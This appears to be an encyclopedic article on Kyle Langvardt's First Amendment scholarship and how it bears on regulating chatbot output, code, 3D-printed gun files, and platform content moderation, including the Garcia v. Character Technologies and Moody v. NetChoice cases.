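# Kyle Langvardt on the First Amendment and the Regulation of Generative AI and Online Platforms

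## Langvardt's work and the free speech law behind it

Kyle Langvardt is a professor at the University of Nebraska College of Law. He studies how the First Amendment's free speech clause limits government regulation of technology, including software, 3D-printed weapons, social media platforms, and apps designed to be hard to put down. His writings bear on three questions that also come up in disputes over chatbots: when a machine's output counts as speech, whether a technology company can claim the constitutional rights of a newspaper, and whether a legislature may regulate a product because people use it compulsively.

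None of Langvardt's articles is mainly about generative AI (models that produce text, images, code or sound in response to a prompt). His most recent one, from February 2025, is about social media. The implications of his work for chatbots are therefore mostly inferences from his arguments about other subjects.

### Career and writings

Langvardt studied philosophy at Earlham College in Indiana and received his law degree from the University of Chicago in 2007. He practiced for two years at the Chicago firm Locke Lord Bissell & Liddell, where his work ranged, according to his curriculum vitae, "from architectural copyright to bail bonds." He then taught business law at Indiana University from 2009 to 2012 and law at the University of Detroit Mercy from 2012 to 2020, where he earned tenure in 2016.

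In August 2020, Langvardt moved to Nebraska as an assistant professor and a faculty fellow of the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center. The law and national security website Lawfare, which has published his work, still lists the fellowship, but his current college profile does not. He became an associate professor with tenure in 2024, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *100 Nebraska faculty receive promotion, tenure* (2024).

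Langvardt's profile at the University of Nebraska College of Law gives his title as "Schmid Professor for Excellence in Research," but he received that award for the 2024–25 academic year. The college's *Faculty* page lists a colleague, Danielle Jefferis, as the 2025–26 holder and Langvardt only as Associate Professor of Law.

In a research agenda attached to the curriculum vitae, Langvardt named two interests: how law adapts to information technology, and "the decades-long extension of First Amendment doctrine" to more and more of public and private life. Most of his main writings sit where the two overlap:

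- *The Replicator and the First Amendment* (2015) warns against a constitutional "freedom to manufacture" with 3D printers.
- *The Doctrinal Toll of "Information as Speech"* (2016) criticizes the idea that data and software are speech as a matter of course.
- *Regulating Online Content Moderation* (2018) proposes legislation to hold platforms to free speech norms when they remove or restrict what users post.
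- *A New Deal for the Online Public Sphere* (2019) traces false news and polarization largely to the platforms' advertising business.
- *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology* (2019) weighs laws against addictive design.
- *Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms* (2020) evaluates four arguments for treating algorithms as speech or as aids to it.
- *Platform Speech Governance and the First Amendment* (2020) rejects the view that content moderation is the platform's own speech.
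- *Can the First Amendment Scale?* (2021) is about what happens to a newspaper's rights in the hands of a company as large as Facebook.
- *On "Confetti Regulation"* (2022), with James Fallows Tierney, cautions securities regulators against policing the look of investment apps such as Robinhood.
- *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* (2023) attacks the cryptocurrency industry's free speech defenses, which Langvardt rates from "weak to frivolous."
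- *Media and Society After Technological Disruption* (2024) is a multiauthor book that he co-edited.
- *Beyond the Editorial Analogy* (2025), with Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota, considers platform regulation after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The University of Nebraska College of Law's announcement of the article (2025) gives its main recommendation: courts should look at what a regulation does in practice to users' communications.

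The confetti essay shows that Langvardt does not always favor regulation. He and Tierney took the problem seriously but called a ban on casino imagery and push notifications the wrong way to deal with it. They thought such a ban could open all of securities law to First Amendment litigation.

### Coverage and protection

The First Amendment bars Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech," and since the 1920s the Supreme Court has applied the same limit to states and cities. The limit applies only to governments, so Facebook can delete a post, and a developer can train a chatbot to refuse a question, without violating anyone's constitutional rights. AEI's *Social Media and the Appearance of Corruption* explains that moderation is lawful because private platforms have First Amendment rights of their own and no First Amendment obligations to their users.

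When someone challenges a law on free speech grounds, the court must first decide whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all. Lawyers call this question coverage, a term that comes largely from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. The court considers the question of protection, whether the Amendment forbids this particular law, only if the activity is covered.

First Amendment coverage cannot extend to everything that uses words, because almost everything people do uses words. Two burglars who plan a break-in by talking have no free speech defense to a conspiracy charge. Alexander Tsesis uses conspiracy to make this point in *The Free Speech Clause as a Deregulatory Tool*, an article presented on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Most of securities law, antitrust law and the law of evidence also governs what people say or write, but Shiffrin observes in *Qualified Absolutism,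 Categorical Balancing, and New Categories* that lawyers do not generally regard this speech as within the First Amendment's scope. He adds that litigators keep challenging those boundaries.

Courts can also uphold restrictions on speech that the First Amendment covers. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a law against campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place because the law protected voters from intimidation, even though it restricted political speech, which courts guard most closely.

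Langvardt worries that courts have widened the First Amendment's coverage decade by decade without saying where it stops. In his view, this lets businesses attack mundane regulation as censorship, and his example is a New York law on credit card surcharges. He also expects judges who do not want to strike down ordinary business rules to soften the tests they apply, which would dilute protection for political and artistic speech as well.

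### Levels of scrutiny

Once a court finds that the First Amendment covers the regulated activity, the outcome depends largely on how the court classifies the law. A law is content-based if it singles out speech for its topic or message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the leading case, a town had set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs directing people to an event such as a church service. Such laws usually face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which a law favors one side of a debate, for instance by allowing praise of a war and punishing criticism of it.

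A content-neutral law applies regardless of what the speech says. A standard example is a volume limit on concerts in a park. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws, under which the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Governments often win under this test and seldom under strict scrutiny, so the parties fight hard over whether a law is content-neutral. For example, Boulton (2025), in *Antitrust enforcement and protected speech*, classifies government control over how platforms organize or present speech as content-based and often viewpoint-based, a classification that states dispute when they defend laws imposing such control.

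A government may punish some kinds of speech for their content. The Supreme Court's short list includes incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity and speech that forms part of a crime. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court refused to add depictions of animal cruelty and rejected the idea that judges may create a new category whenever they think a type of speech does more harm than good. A legislature therefore cannot add chatbot advice to the list merely by showing that the advice is dangerous.

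In practice, the rule that content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny has more exceptions than the official account suggests. Shiffrin thinks there are more unprotected categories than the Court lists, and cites a suggestion that there are at least forty-eight. Randy Kozel reviewed the case law in *Content Under Pressure* (2022) and found that content-based laws survive in many settings. On his reading, the rule courts actually hold to is the one against viewpoint discrimination.

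### Editorial discretion and Section 230

Newspapers also have the right to choose what they publish, which lawyers call editorial discretion. The main case is *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). A Florida statute required any newspaper that attacked a political candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply on request, free of charge and as prominently as the attack. The *Miami Herald* ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature in 1972. He sued when the paper refused to print his replies.

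The Supreme Court unanimously struck the statute down. It reasoned that a forced reply takes up type, time and space, and that an editor who knows that criticizing a candidate will trigger one may decide not to publish the criticism. The Court added that the statute would fail even if compliance cost the paper nothing, because deciding what a newspaper prints and how it treats public issues and officials is the editors' job, not the government's.

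Tornillo's side had a serious argument about concentration. By the 1970s many cities had only one newspaper, so a citizen it attacked had no comparable place to reply. The Court set out that argument at some length and still ruled for the *Herald*. Langvardt raises the same concern about platforms, on a larger scale. According to the abstract of *Can the First Amendment Scale?* published by The Volokh Conspiracy, leaving editors alone serves free speech at a newspaper but concentrates "unchecked censorial power" at a company that handles millions of posts a day. Langvardt and Rozenshtein use the term "editorial analogy" for the argument that *Tornillo* applies to platforms because a platform moderating posts is like a newspaper editing its pages.

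Platforms have also been able to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but usually not Facebook. It also shields services from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

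Because that shield was in place and platforms had little other regulation to challenge, courts rarely had to decide how the First Amendment itself protects a platform that moderates content. Langvardt and Rozenshtein make this observation in the introduction to their article *Beyond the Editorial Analogy*, which Volokh (2025) excerpted.

### A ban on chatbot advice

A hypothetical statute shows how much depends on whether the First Amendment covers an activity. Suppose a state legislature, alarmed about eating disorders, forbids companies to operate chatbots that advise users on how to lose weight by fasting, and a developer sues.

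If the chatbot's output is speech, the state faces strict scrutiny. Advice on fasting is not a threat, a fraud or an incitement to crime, and after *Stevens* the court cannot create a new category of unprotected speech for it. The statute is also content-based, because whether a conversation breaks the law depends on what the chatbot wrote about food. The state can probably establish a compelling interest in the health of minors, but it will have more trouble explaining why the ban must also cover adults.

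The state will also have to deal with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm. It also faulted the state for leaving other violent entertainment freely available to the same children. Similarly, this statute doesn't restrict the fasting advice that fills diet books and websites, and the developer would very likely win.

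The state would have a better chance of defending a law that closed every chatbot session after two hours, whatever the subject. A court might well treat such a law as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny.

If the output is not speech, the fasting ban is an ordinary product regulation, and the court applies rational basis review, which upholds a law that has some reasonable connection to a legitimate goal. The state needs no studies. Under *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), a case about who may fit eyeglasses, judges may even supply a justification that the legislature never voiced. A legislature may also address one part of a problem and leave the rest, so the diet books no longer matter. The state wins on the same facts about eating disorders, unless the statute is hopelessly vague or conflicts with federal law.

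Since a chatbot has no constitutional rights, the developer's lawyers would have to invoke someone else's speech right, such as the user's. The First Amendment interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it, is called listener rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees and did not need to decide whether the foreign publishers had any.

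Another precedent involves Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners displayed him for money in Augusta, Georgia. A federal appeals court refused to hear a free speech claim on the cat's behalf because Blackie was not a person. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that this holding leaves open whether someone who wanted to hear the cat had a claim of their own.

Scholars disagree about whether listener rights are enough for the First Amendment to cover chatbots. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that they are. He adds that developers have a claim too, because they exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Peter Salib reaches a similar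 conclusion in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), arguing that no one with First Amendment rights communicates when a chatbot produces text. Sunstein (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that AI is not human, but restrictions on it may raise serious First Amendment problems when they affect human speakers or listeners.

The case against coverage looks attractive for the fasting statute because the statute's purpose is benign, but a legislature with worse aims would have the same freedom to regulate. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without First Amendment protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. That may slightly overstate the danger, since courts also strike down laws on conduct, such as flag burning, when the government's aim is to suppress a message. But a developer would have to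 prove that aim, and legislatures rarely state it openly.

In May 2025, a federal court became the first to face the coverage question. It let most claims proceed against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI and Google but would not rule on whether the chatbots' output was speech, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported. At that early stage, the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, according to Lyons (2026) in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, and the case settled before any court had to decide.

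## Whether code, information and AI output are speech

### Files for printing guns

Langvardt came to the question of whether the First Amendment covers code through 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs called CAD files. In 2013 the State Department told Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, to take ten weapon designs off his website while it considered whether export rules applied to them. Wilson complied and did not sue at the time. In *The Replicator and the First Amendment* (dated 2014 by the journal and 2015 in Langvardt's curriculum vitae), Langvardt asked what would follow if courts treated CAD files as speech.

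Langvardt imagines a printer so cheap that people download their goods instead of buying them. Safety rules would then have to govern the files, because nobody can inspect millions of home printers. But if every file is speech, a ban on the file for a dangerous cigarette lighter restricts speech based on its content and faces strict scrutiny. A licensing rule becomes a prior restraint, a requirement of official permission before publication, which courts presume invalid. He compares the result to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Its name is now shorthand for judges overruling ordinary economic laws.

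*Remarks on 3D Printing, Free Speech, and Lochner* (2016) gives a more everyday version of the argument. Someone who orders a hammer from Amazon is shopping, and Langvardt thinks someone who buys a digital file for a hammer and prints it at home is still shopping, because the only difference is that UPS doesn't deliver the hammer.

Langvardt also rejects the position that code is not speech, along with the two usual arguments for it. The first argument is that hardly anyone can read code. He responds that the First Amendment covers Jackson Pollock's paintings and "Jabberwocky," which have no clear message either, and that programmers often find code clearer than English. The second argument is that code does things. He responds that money, sound trucks and sleeping bags do things too, and people use all of them to express themselves.

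Langvardt argues that speech is something people do, and that no object is speech in itself. A book, for example, is not speech when it props open a door. Following the lawyer Lee Tien, he asks whether someone is using a file to perform a speech act. Wilson's plastic pistol reportedly shot badly, and he seems to have published its design to show that gun control could not survive the internet, so he was performing a speech act. A collector who downloads a design because he wants a gun is not. Wilson's claim would get intermediate scrutiny and probably fail, while a court could dismiss the collector's claim as frivolous.

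This approach is sensible for deciding a lawsuit but harder to administer. The two men may handle identical files, and a website that must quickly decide whether to remove one cannot hold a hearing on the uploader's motives. Langvardt also admits that careful rulings end up being used in ways the judges did not intend. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covered DVD-decryption code on a hacker magazine's website, though it upheld the ban on posting the code. The court remarked in passing that even "dry information" had received protection. Lawyers for a company that sold prescription records later relied on that remark, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using such records for drug marketing. Langvardt concedes that the company would have won without *Corley*.

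### What the claims cost

In *The Doctrinal Toll of "Information as Speech"* (2016), Langvardt argues that treating code as speech poses little danger to product regulation, because judges will weaken their First Amendment tests before they dismantle the regulatory state. Lawyers then use the weakened tests in cases about real expression.

The history of the "secondary effects" doctrine shows how this could happen. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court reviewed a zoning rule that applied only to adult cinemas. The rule was content-based by any ordinary definition, but the Court called it content-neutral because the city was worried about secondary effects such as crime and falling property values. Courts later applied this reasoning to software, holding that a law aimed at what code does is not aimed at what it expresses. Carried far enough, the same reasoning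 would let a city ban antiwar leaflets to prevent litter.

The evidence that the damage has spread is mixed. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about signs, the Court went the other way, holding that a law that draws distinctions by content faces strict scrutiny even if its motive is harmless. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court did apply intermediate scrutiny to an age-verification law for pornography sites, though its earlier internet cases had pointed to strict scrutiny. But that case was about children and sexual material, not code. Langvardt explains persuasively why judges soften tests, but he has less evidence for his prediction that software cases in particular will weaken protection for political speech.

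### Four modes of protection

Arguments about software and speech often run several claims together. In *Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms* (2020), Langvardt separates four that "have little if anything to do with one another." His 2020 curriculum vitae lists them, and his other writings and the case law supply examples:

- Algorithms might utter speech. The claim is about the output, such as a search engine's answer to a query.
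- Algorithms might be speech. The claim is about the code itself, read as a text.
- People might use algorithms as props or illustrations. Wilson's pistol design is one example, and encryption code that a professor posts for students is another.
- Algorithms might be communications technologies. The claim is that people need them in order to speak to one another, as they once needed printing presses.

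The chapter came out before ChatGPT, so applying it to generative AI is an inference, but it applies well. A chatbot's reply raises the first claim, and the model's underlying file raises the second. A researcher who makes a model misbehave in front of an audience is using the model as a prop. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot could make the fourth claim. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

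In the same curriculum vitae, Langvardt described an article in progress, tentatively titled *Speech and Control*, that would deny First Amendment protection to "control-oriented communications," such as the messages that keep a supply chain stocked. By that standard, instructions that an AI agent sends to a warehouse's software would count as control rather than anyone's protected speech, even if they were written in English.

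### Why weak claims are still useful

In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* (2023), Langvardt counts nine rulings since 2000 that dealt with a "code is speech" claim beyond the opening stage of a case. The government won all nine. Judges upheld bans on software that unlocks DVDs, the indictment of an engineer who exported nuclear reactor simulation software to Iran, and a registration rule for sellers of trading-advice software.

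The claim that code is speech had its one major win in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). A graduate student wanted to present an encryption algorithm abroad, and the State Department required him to get permission first. The appeals court ruled for him because the government was deliberately slowing the science of cryptography. The judges said they were not holding that all software is expressive, and the court later withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case.

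A more recent decision goes further than most of the nine. Defense Distributed, Wilson's company, challenged a New Jersey law against distributing gun files, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its claims. According to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, the court held that many types of code get no First Amendment protection. Everytown campaigns for gun control and has an interest in reading the decision broadly. By its account, the court did what Langvardt had recommended a decade earlier. It examined whether the First Amendment covered the code, while other judges had assumed coverage and then upheld the law.

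Langvardt gives two reasons why the cryptocurrency industry keeps making a free speech argument that loses. The first is marketing, because talk of "financial censorship" appeals to people who buy cryptocurrency. The second is that a speech claim can help win a case about something else. Under the canon of constitutional avoidance, a court that can read a statute in two ways prefers the reading that raises no serious constitutional doubt. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress before it settles a matter of great economic or political importance. A company that makes its free speech claim look serious can therefore ask a judge to read the agency's powers narrowly, without having to win on free speech. Langvardt wants courts and agencies to rebut such claims in language that ordinary investors can follow.

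One of Langvardt's main examples is the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that disguises the source of cryptocurrency and that North Korea had used to launder stolen money. The dispute later turned out well for the industry when a federal appeals court ruled against the sanctions in 2024 because of the statute's wording. The ruling fits Langvardt's view that the real contest is over agency power, but it doesn't show that the free speech rhetoric made any difference.

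### One gun file from two sources

Suppose a state bans the distribution of files for printing a certain gun part. A man posts such a file on his website. A user asks an AI model for the same part, and the model generates an identical file. The state takes legal action against the man and the model's developer. Langvardt has not analyzed this case, so what follows is an inference from his categories.

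The man's case depends on why he posted the file. If he posted it as a protest, he has a speech claim, and the court applies intermediate scrutiny. The state should still win, because it aims to control working guns and would ban the file whatever his politics. If he posted it so that people could make the part, he has no speech claim.

The developer has a weaker claim than the protester. It did not choose this file or try to tell anyone anything with it, so the first mode gives it little support. The second mode doesn't help either, because Langvardt doesn't think a file is speech merely because it is written in symbols. The user may have a claim under the third mode, for example if she is a lecturer showing a class how easily the model produces gun parts. If she only wants the part, she is in the same position as Langvardt's collector, and it makes no difference that a model wrote the file.

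The fourth mode is more promising for the developer, but it doesn't fit this law, which takes away only one kind of file. People use chatbots to communicate, and a statute that shut the model down would burden all of that communication.

The result changes if the user asks how the part works and the model answers in three paragraphs of English. The user may want to build the part, write a novel or draft a bill. People ordinarily read such prose to learn something, and Langvardt's collector example no longer settles the question.

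### Rival accounts of AI output

Most scholars who write about chatbots look for a general rule, and Salib bases his on the absence of a speaker. The makers of a video game have something to convey, but a chatbot's developer builds a system that can produce almost any idea, including many that neither developer nor user has considered. Salib argues that the chatbot's answers are no more the developer's expression than a child's remarks are her parents'. He still allows AI output some protection, but he worries that full protection would invalidate safety laws, with consequences for humanity that he thinks "could be dire." That worry is a reason to want his rule, though it doesn't show that existing law contains it.

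Lyons answers that the hunt for a human speaker is a "misguided side quest." Barthold, in a paper published by TechFreedom, likewise starts from the reader's rights. The case law on listeners' rights is strong, but it doesn't quite cover AI output. The foreign propagandists in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* may have had no constitutional rights, but they were people with something to say, so the case doesn't establish a right to receive text that nobody meant.

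In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) propose a clearer test, under which something counts as speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it. A newspaper editor would pass, but not a developer whose model is answering a million strangers. Judges could apply this test without a theory of machine minds. But a radio host who puts a caller on the air doesn't know what the caller will say either. The test also stops excluding AI text once a person reads a chatbot's paragraph and posts it, because that person knows what it says.

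Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* summarizes an article by Procaccini and Tam that reaches the opposite conclusion. They argue that designing, training and deploying a model are expressive acts because human choices and values enter at every stage. Human choices do enter at every stage, but they also go into designing a car, so their presence alone doesn't make an act expressive. The argument is strongest where a developer has deliberately shaped how a model treats a subject, and weaker for an answer that no one at the company expected.

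The strongest argument for protecting AI output may rest on the rights of its users. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely partly on those rights, and an introduction posted by the Journal of Free Speech Law (2026) describes them as the rights to receive information and to create one's own speech. A candidate who drafts a leaflet with a chatbot suffers a real loss if the state forbids the chatbot to discuss her opponent. But the argument is hard to limit, because the gun collector also wants to receive information, and Langvardt often complains that everything in the universe is information if described abstractly enough.

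Langvardt's approach would probably lead to the conclusion Volokh and his co-authors reach on the leaflet and the one Salib reaches on the gun file. Both conclusions seem right. But the approach provides no rule in advance for a developer handling millions of requests a day, or for a legislature trying to write one.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her teenage son, who had become obsessed with one of its chatbots, killed himself. According to ALEC's *Balancing Free Speech and Online Safety in the AI Era*, she alleged that the company had designed the product negligently, failed to warn of foreseeable risks and sold a "sexualized product" that could manipulate minors.

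The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, relying largely on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she declined to treat the output as speech because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together would qualify. She let the product liability claims go forward where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

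Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the judge's answer as negative, and argues that the First Amendment may still cover some AI output, though not all of it. "Negative" is too strong, because the judge left the company free to try again with a better argument. The company never had to, because the case settled. Her order was also a preliminary one from a trial court, so it doesn't bind any other court.

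The judge in Garcia's case asked whether the chatbot's words are speech. Langvardt thinks courts should avoid this kind of question because it treats speech as something to be found in an object. The judge's distinction between a defective app and the ideas expressed in it is closer to his approach, but it is hard to draw in a case like this, where the alleged defect consisted largely of what the chatbot wrote to Garcia's son.

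### Weights, outputs and licenses

Legislators worried about dangerous AI could regulate the release of a model's weights, what the model produces, or whether a developer may release it at all. Langvardt has not written about laws of this kind, so the analysis below extends his reasoning to them.

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. On Langvardt's view, a court should ask why someone is releasing the weights, and the fact that people don't read them for pleasure doesn't decide whether they are speech. A company that releases weights as a product looks like a seller of hammer files. A researcher who publishes them so that colleagues can study a flaw looks more like the professor with his encryption code, and a restriction on that release would get intermediate scrutiny.

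The government's record in the code cases suggests that it would usually win even then, if its concern is what the model can do. It would struggle to defend a restriction on weights meant to keep foreigners from learning how such models work, because the court in *Bernstein* rejected a rule with a similar purpose. Developers also have an argument that gun publishers lack, because banning a model's weights prevents the essays and translations people would have written with it, not just the making of a gun. A court applying intermediate scrutiny has to ask whether the law burdens too much of that speech.

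Bans on dangerous outputs are harder to defend. A ban on explaining how to culture a pathogen is content-based, like the ban on fasting advice, so it faces strict scrutiny if the First Amendment covers the explanation. The state has an easier case when a chatbot's output falls outside the First Amendment's protection, because a law may then punish it, as Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*.

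For other outputs, the most useful precedent is the trading-software case on Langvardt's list, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). The program generated buy and sell instructions that customers were supposed to follow without thinking. The appeals court saw no real difference between that and a program that placed the trades itself. By the same reasoning, a state could ban a model from producing working malware, because the user only has to run it. A laboratory protocol is harder to classify, because one person may follow it step by step while a student or a biosecurity official may read it to understand the danger. Many of the outputs that frighten legislators are explanations, and Langvardt's method gives the state a weaker defense for regulating those than for regulating outputs that work like tools.

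Licensing and testing before release would probably alarm a free speech lawyer most of the three, because prior restraint doctrine grew out of opposition to press licensing. If the First Amendment covers the release of a model, the government must overcome a heavy presumption against the law. It must also decide applications quickly, allow prompt court review and justify any refusal in court. But the government also certifies aircraft parts and licenses pesticides, and people don't generally regard those decisions as censorship. *The Replicator* uses both examples to show how much ordinary regulation would become suspect if design files were speech.

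Whether a licensing law survives would therefore depend largely on what its test measures. Checking whether a model can break into a power grid resembles aircraft certification, but checking whether its answers about immigration are balanced is the work of a press censor, and calling the model a product should not save a law that requires the second check. Vague criteria would blur the difference. Courts are most suspicious of permit systems that give an official broad power to favor some content over other content, so a statute that listed the dangerous capabilities and set a deadline for the decision would be much more likely to be upheld than one that let an agency reject any model it found "harmful."

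If a federal agency extended an old export or product safety statute to AI models, developers could do what the crypto industry does and use a doubtful speech claim to help argue that Congress never gave the agency that power. Clear authorization from Congress would greatly weaken that argument, and developers would then have to win on the First Amendment itself.

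## Whether platforms have a newspaper's editorial rights

Social media companies have a simpler free speech argument than AI developers do. They argue that they may choose what to carry, just as a newspaper may choose what to print. When Langvardt discussed this argument in 2018, he expected it to do well in court. He has since developed a way of judging platform laws that doesn't depend on the comparison with newspapers, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision is a partial obstacle to it.

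### Private censorship

In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court described the internet, and social media in particular, as the most important place to exchange views. In *Regulating Online Content Moderation*, Langvardt (2018) pointed out that a few companies controlled who could speak there. Facebook had suspended Rohingya groups that were reporting the ethnic cleansing of their people in Myanmar, and had blacklisted photos of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue. Its moderators spent about ten seconds on each flagged item, and the public did not see their rules until someone leaked them in 2017.

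Langvardt thought platforms had to keep moderating. Posting online is cheap, fast and often anonymous, so an unmoderated service fills with spam and abuse. ChatRoulette, a site that paired strangers for video chats, soon filled with men exposing themselves. But a company that screens posts on a large scale is running a system of prior restraint, which Langvardt compared to Golden Shield, the Chinese government's online censorship system.

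Langvardt concluded that only Congress could impose free speech duties on platforms. To impose them, courts would have to treat the companies as governments, as the Supreme Court did with a company-owned town in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). But the town's owners needed a court to keep out an unwanted speaker, while YouTube can delete a video itself. The Federal Communications Commission could not impose them either, because it may not place equal-access duties on "information services," which probably include Facebook. State laws would conflict with Section 230 and with constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce.

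Langvardt then examined three kinds of federal statute. The most aggressive would bar dominant platforms from interfering with users' speech rights. It might exempt platforms with fewer than fifty million users, and protect larger ones that had clear policies, followed them in good faith and corrected obvious mistakes. An agency could check moderation algorithms by feeding them sample posts and counting the errors.

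Another statute would let users switch filters on and off. Someone would still have to decide which filters users could not turn off, and many people would never change the default settings. Congress could instead require companies only to disclose their rules. Langvardt doubted that disclosure would help unpopular speakers much, because the public may well want platforms to censor them.

Langvardt recommended none of these statutes outright. An agency with power over moderation would be a new and immensely important institution, and he admitted that industry might capture it or a president might sabotage it. But he considered it more dangerous to leave moderation entirely to the companies, partly because officials can privately pressure a few executives. After the 2012 attack in Benghazi, for example, the Obama administration asked YouTube to review an anti-Muslim video, and YouTube declined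 to take it down. Langvardt is right to worry about such pressure, but an agency that approved moderation policies would give officials a formal way to apply it.

### Users' speech and the problem of scale

By December 2020, Langvardt had turned from the laws Congress might enact to how judges should review them. In a paper for Lawfare, he called it absurd to let the First Amendment become a mandate for a few corporate heads to rule public discourse. He proposed that courts judge a law regulating the dominant platforms' content policies by its effects on users' speech. If a state forbade Facebook to delete a candidate's account, for instance, the court would mainly consider how the rule affected communication among Facebook's users.

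Traditional First Amendment doctrine assumes that public debate can mostly regulate itself, but Langvardt doubted that this holds on services that earn advertising money from whatever goes viral. He acknowledged that, at worst, courts might have to weaken the Amendment's guarantees. He hoped regulators would instead find content-neutral ways to slow online speech, such as limiting mass forwarding.

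*Can the First Amendment Scale?* (2021) explains why a newspaper's editorial rights work badly for Facebook. An editor who rejects an essay makes one decision, and the writer can try another paper. A platform that handles millions of items a day sets the rules for much of a country's conversation, and a person it bans may have nowhere comparable to go.

In the abstract that The Volokh Conspiracy published, Langvardt wrote that fixing this would mean a weaker editorial right and a smaller role for judges in defining free speech law. The volume of moderation may explain the smaller role for judges. In 2018, he estimated that Facebook's moderators got through about 45,000 posts a minute, roughly five percent of everything users posted. No court could hear more than a tiny fraction of the resulting disputes. The practical questions for an agency to settle would be how many errors to tolerate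 and how to measure them.

Langvardt considered both changes risky. A weaker editorial right would be hard to confine to Facebook, since newspaper websites also host readers' comments. And officials who set error rates lack a judge's independence.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed the kind of state laws that Langvardt had expected to fail. Florida's law applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It barred them from suspending political candidates during a campaign, promoting or demoting posts by or about candidates, and restricting a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. Texas prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or demonetizing posts because of their viewpoint. Both states also required platforms to explain removals to affected users.

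NetChoice and another trade association brought facial challenges, which attacked each law as a whole. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled for the platforms because it regarded moderation as editorial judgment. The Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas and held that moderation was not speech.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside both lower-court rulings. A facial challenge on free speech grounds succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. They hadn't worked out whether the laws also reached direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, or Uber, where the answer might be different.

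Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, went on to correct the Fifth Circuit. Besides *Tornillo*, she relied on cases in which the Court had refused to make a utility company carry an advocacy group's material in its newsletter, or to make parade organizers admit a group whose message they didn't want. She reasoned that the First Amendment protects anyone who compiles other people's speech into an expressive product and wants to leave something out. She added that it made no difference that Facebook accepts nearly everything, because the parade organizers had been lenient too.

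Kagan also rejected Texas's justification for the law, which was to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. She held that a government may not restrict private speech to achieve its own idea of balance. The Texas law would therefore probably fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to the main feeds.

Five justices, including Kagan, joined the whole opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined part of it but objected to previewing the outcome. Justice Samuel Alito, writing also for Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the Court had decided only that NetChoice failed to prove its facial challenge. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet case back to the lower courts* quotes him calling the rest "nonbinding dicta," meaning remarks not needed to decide the case.

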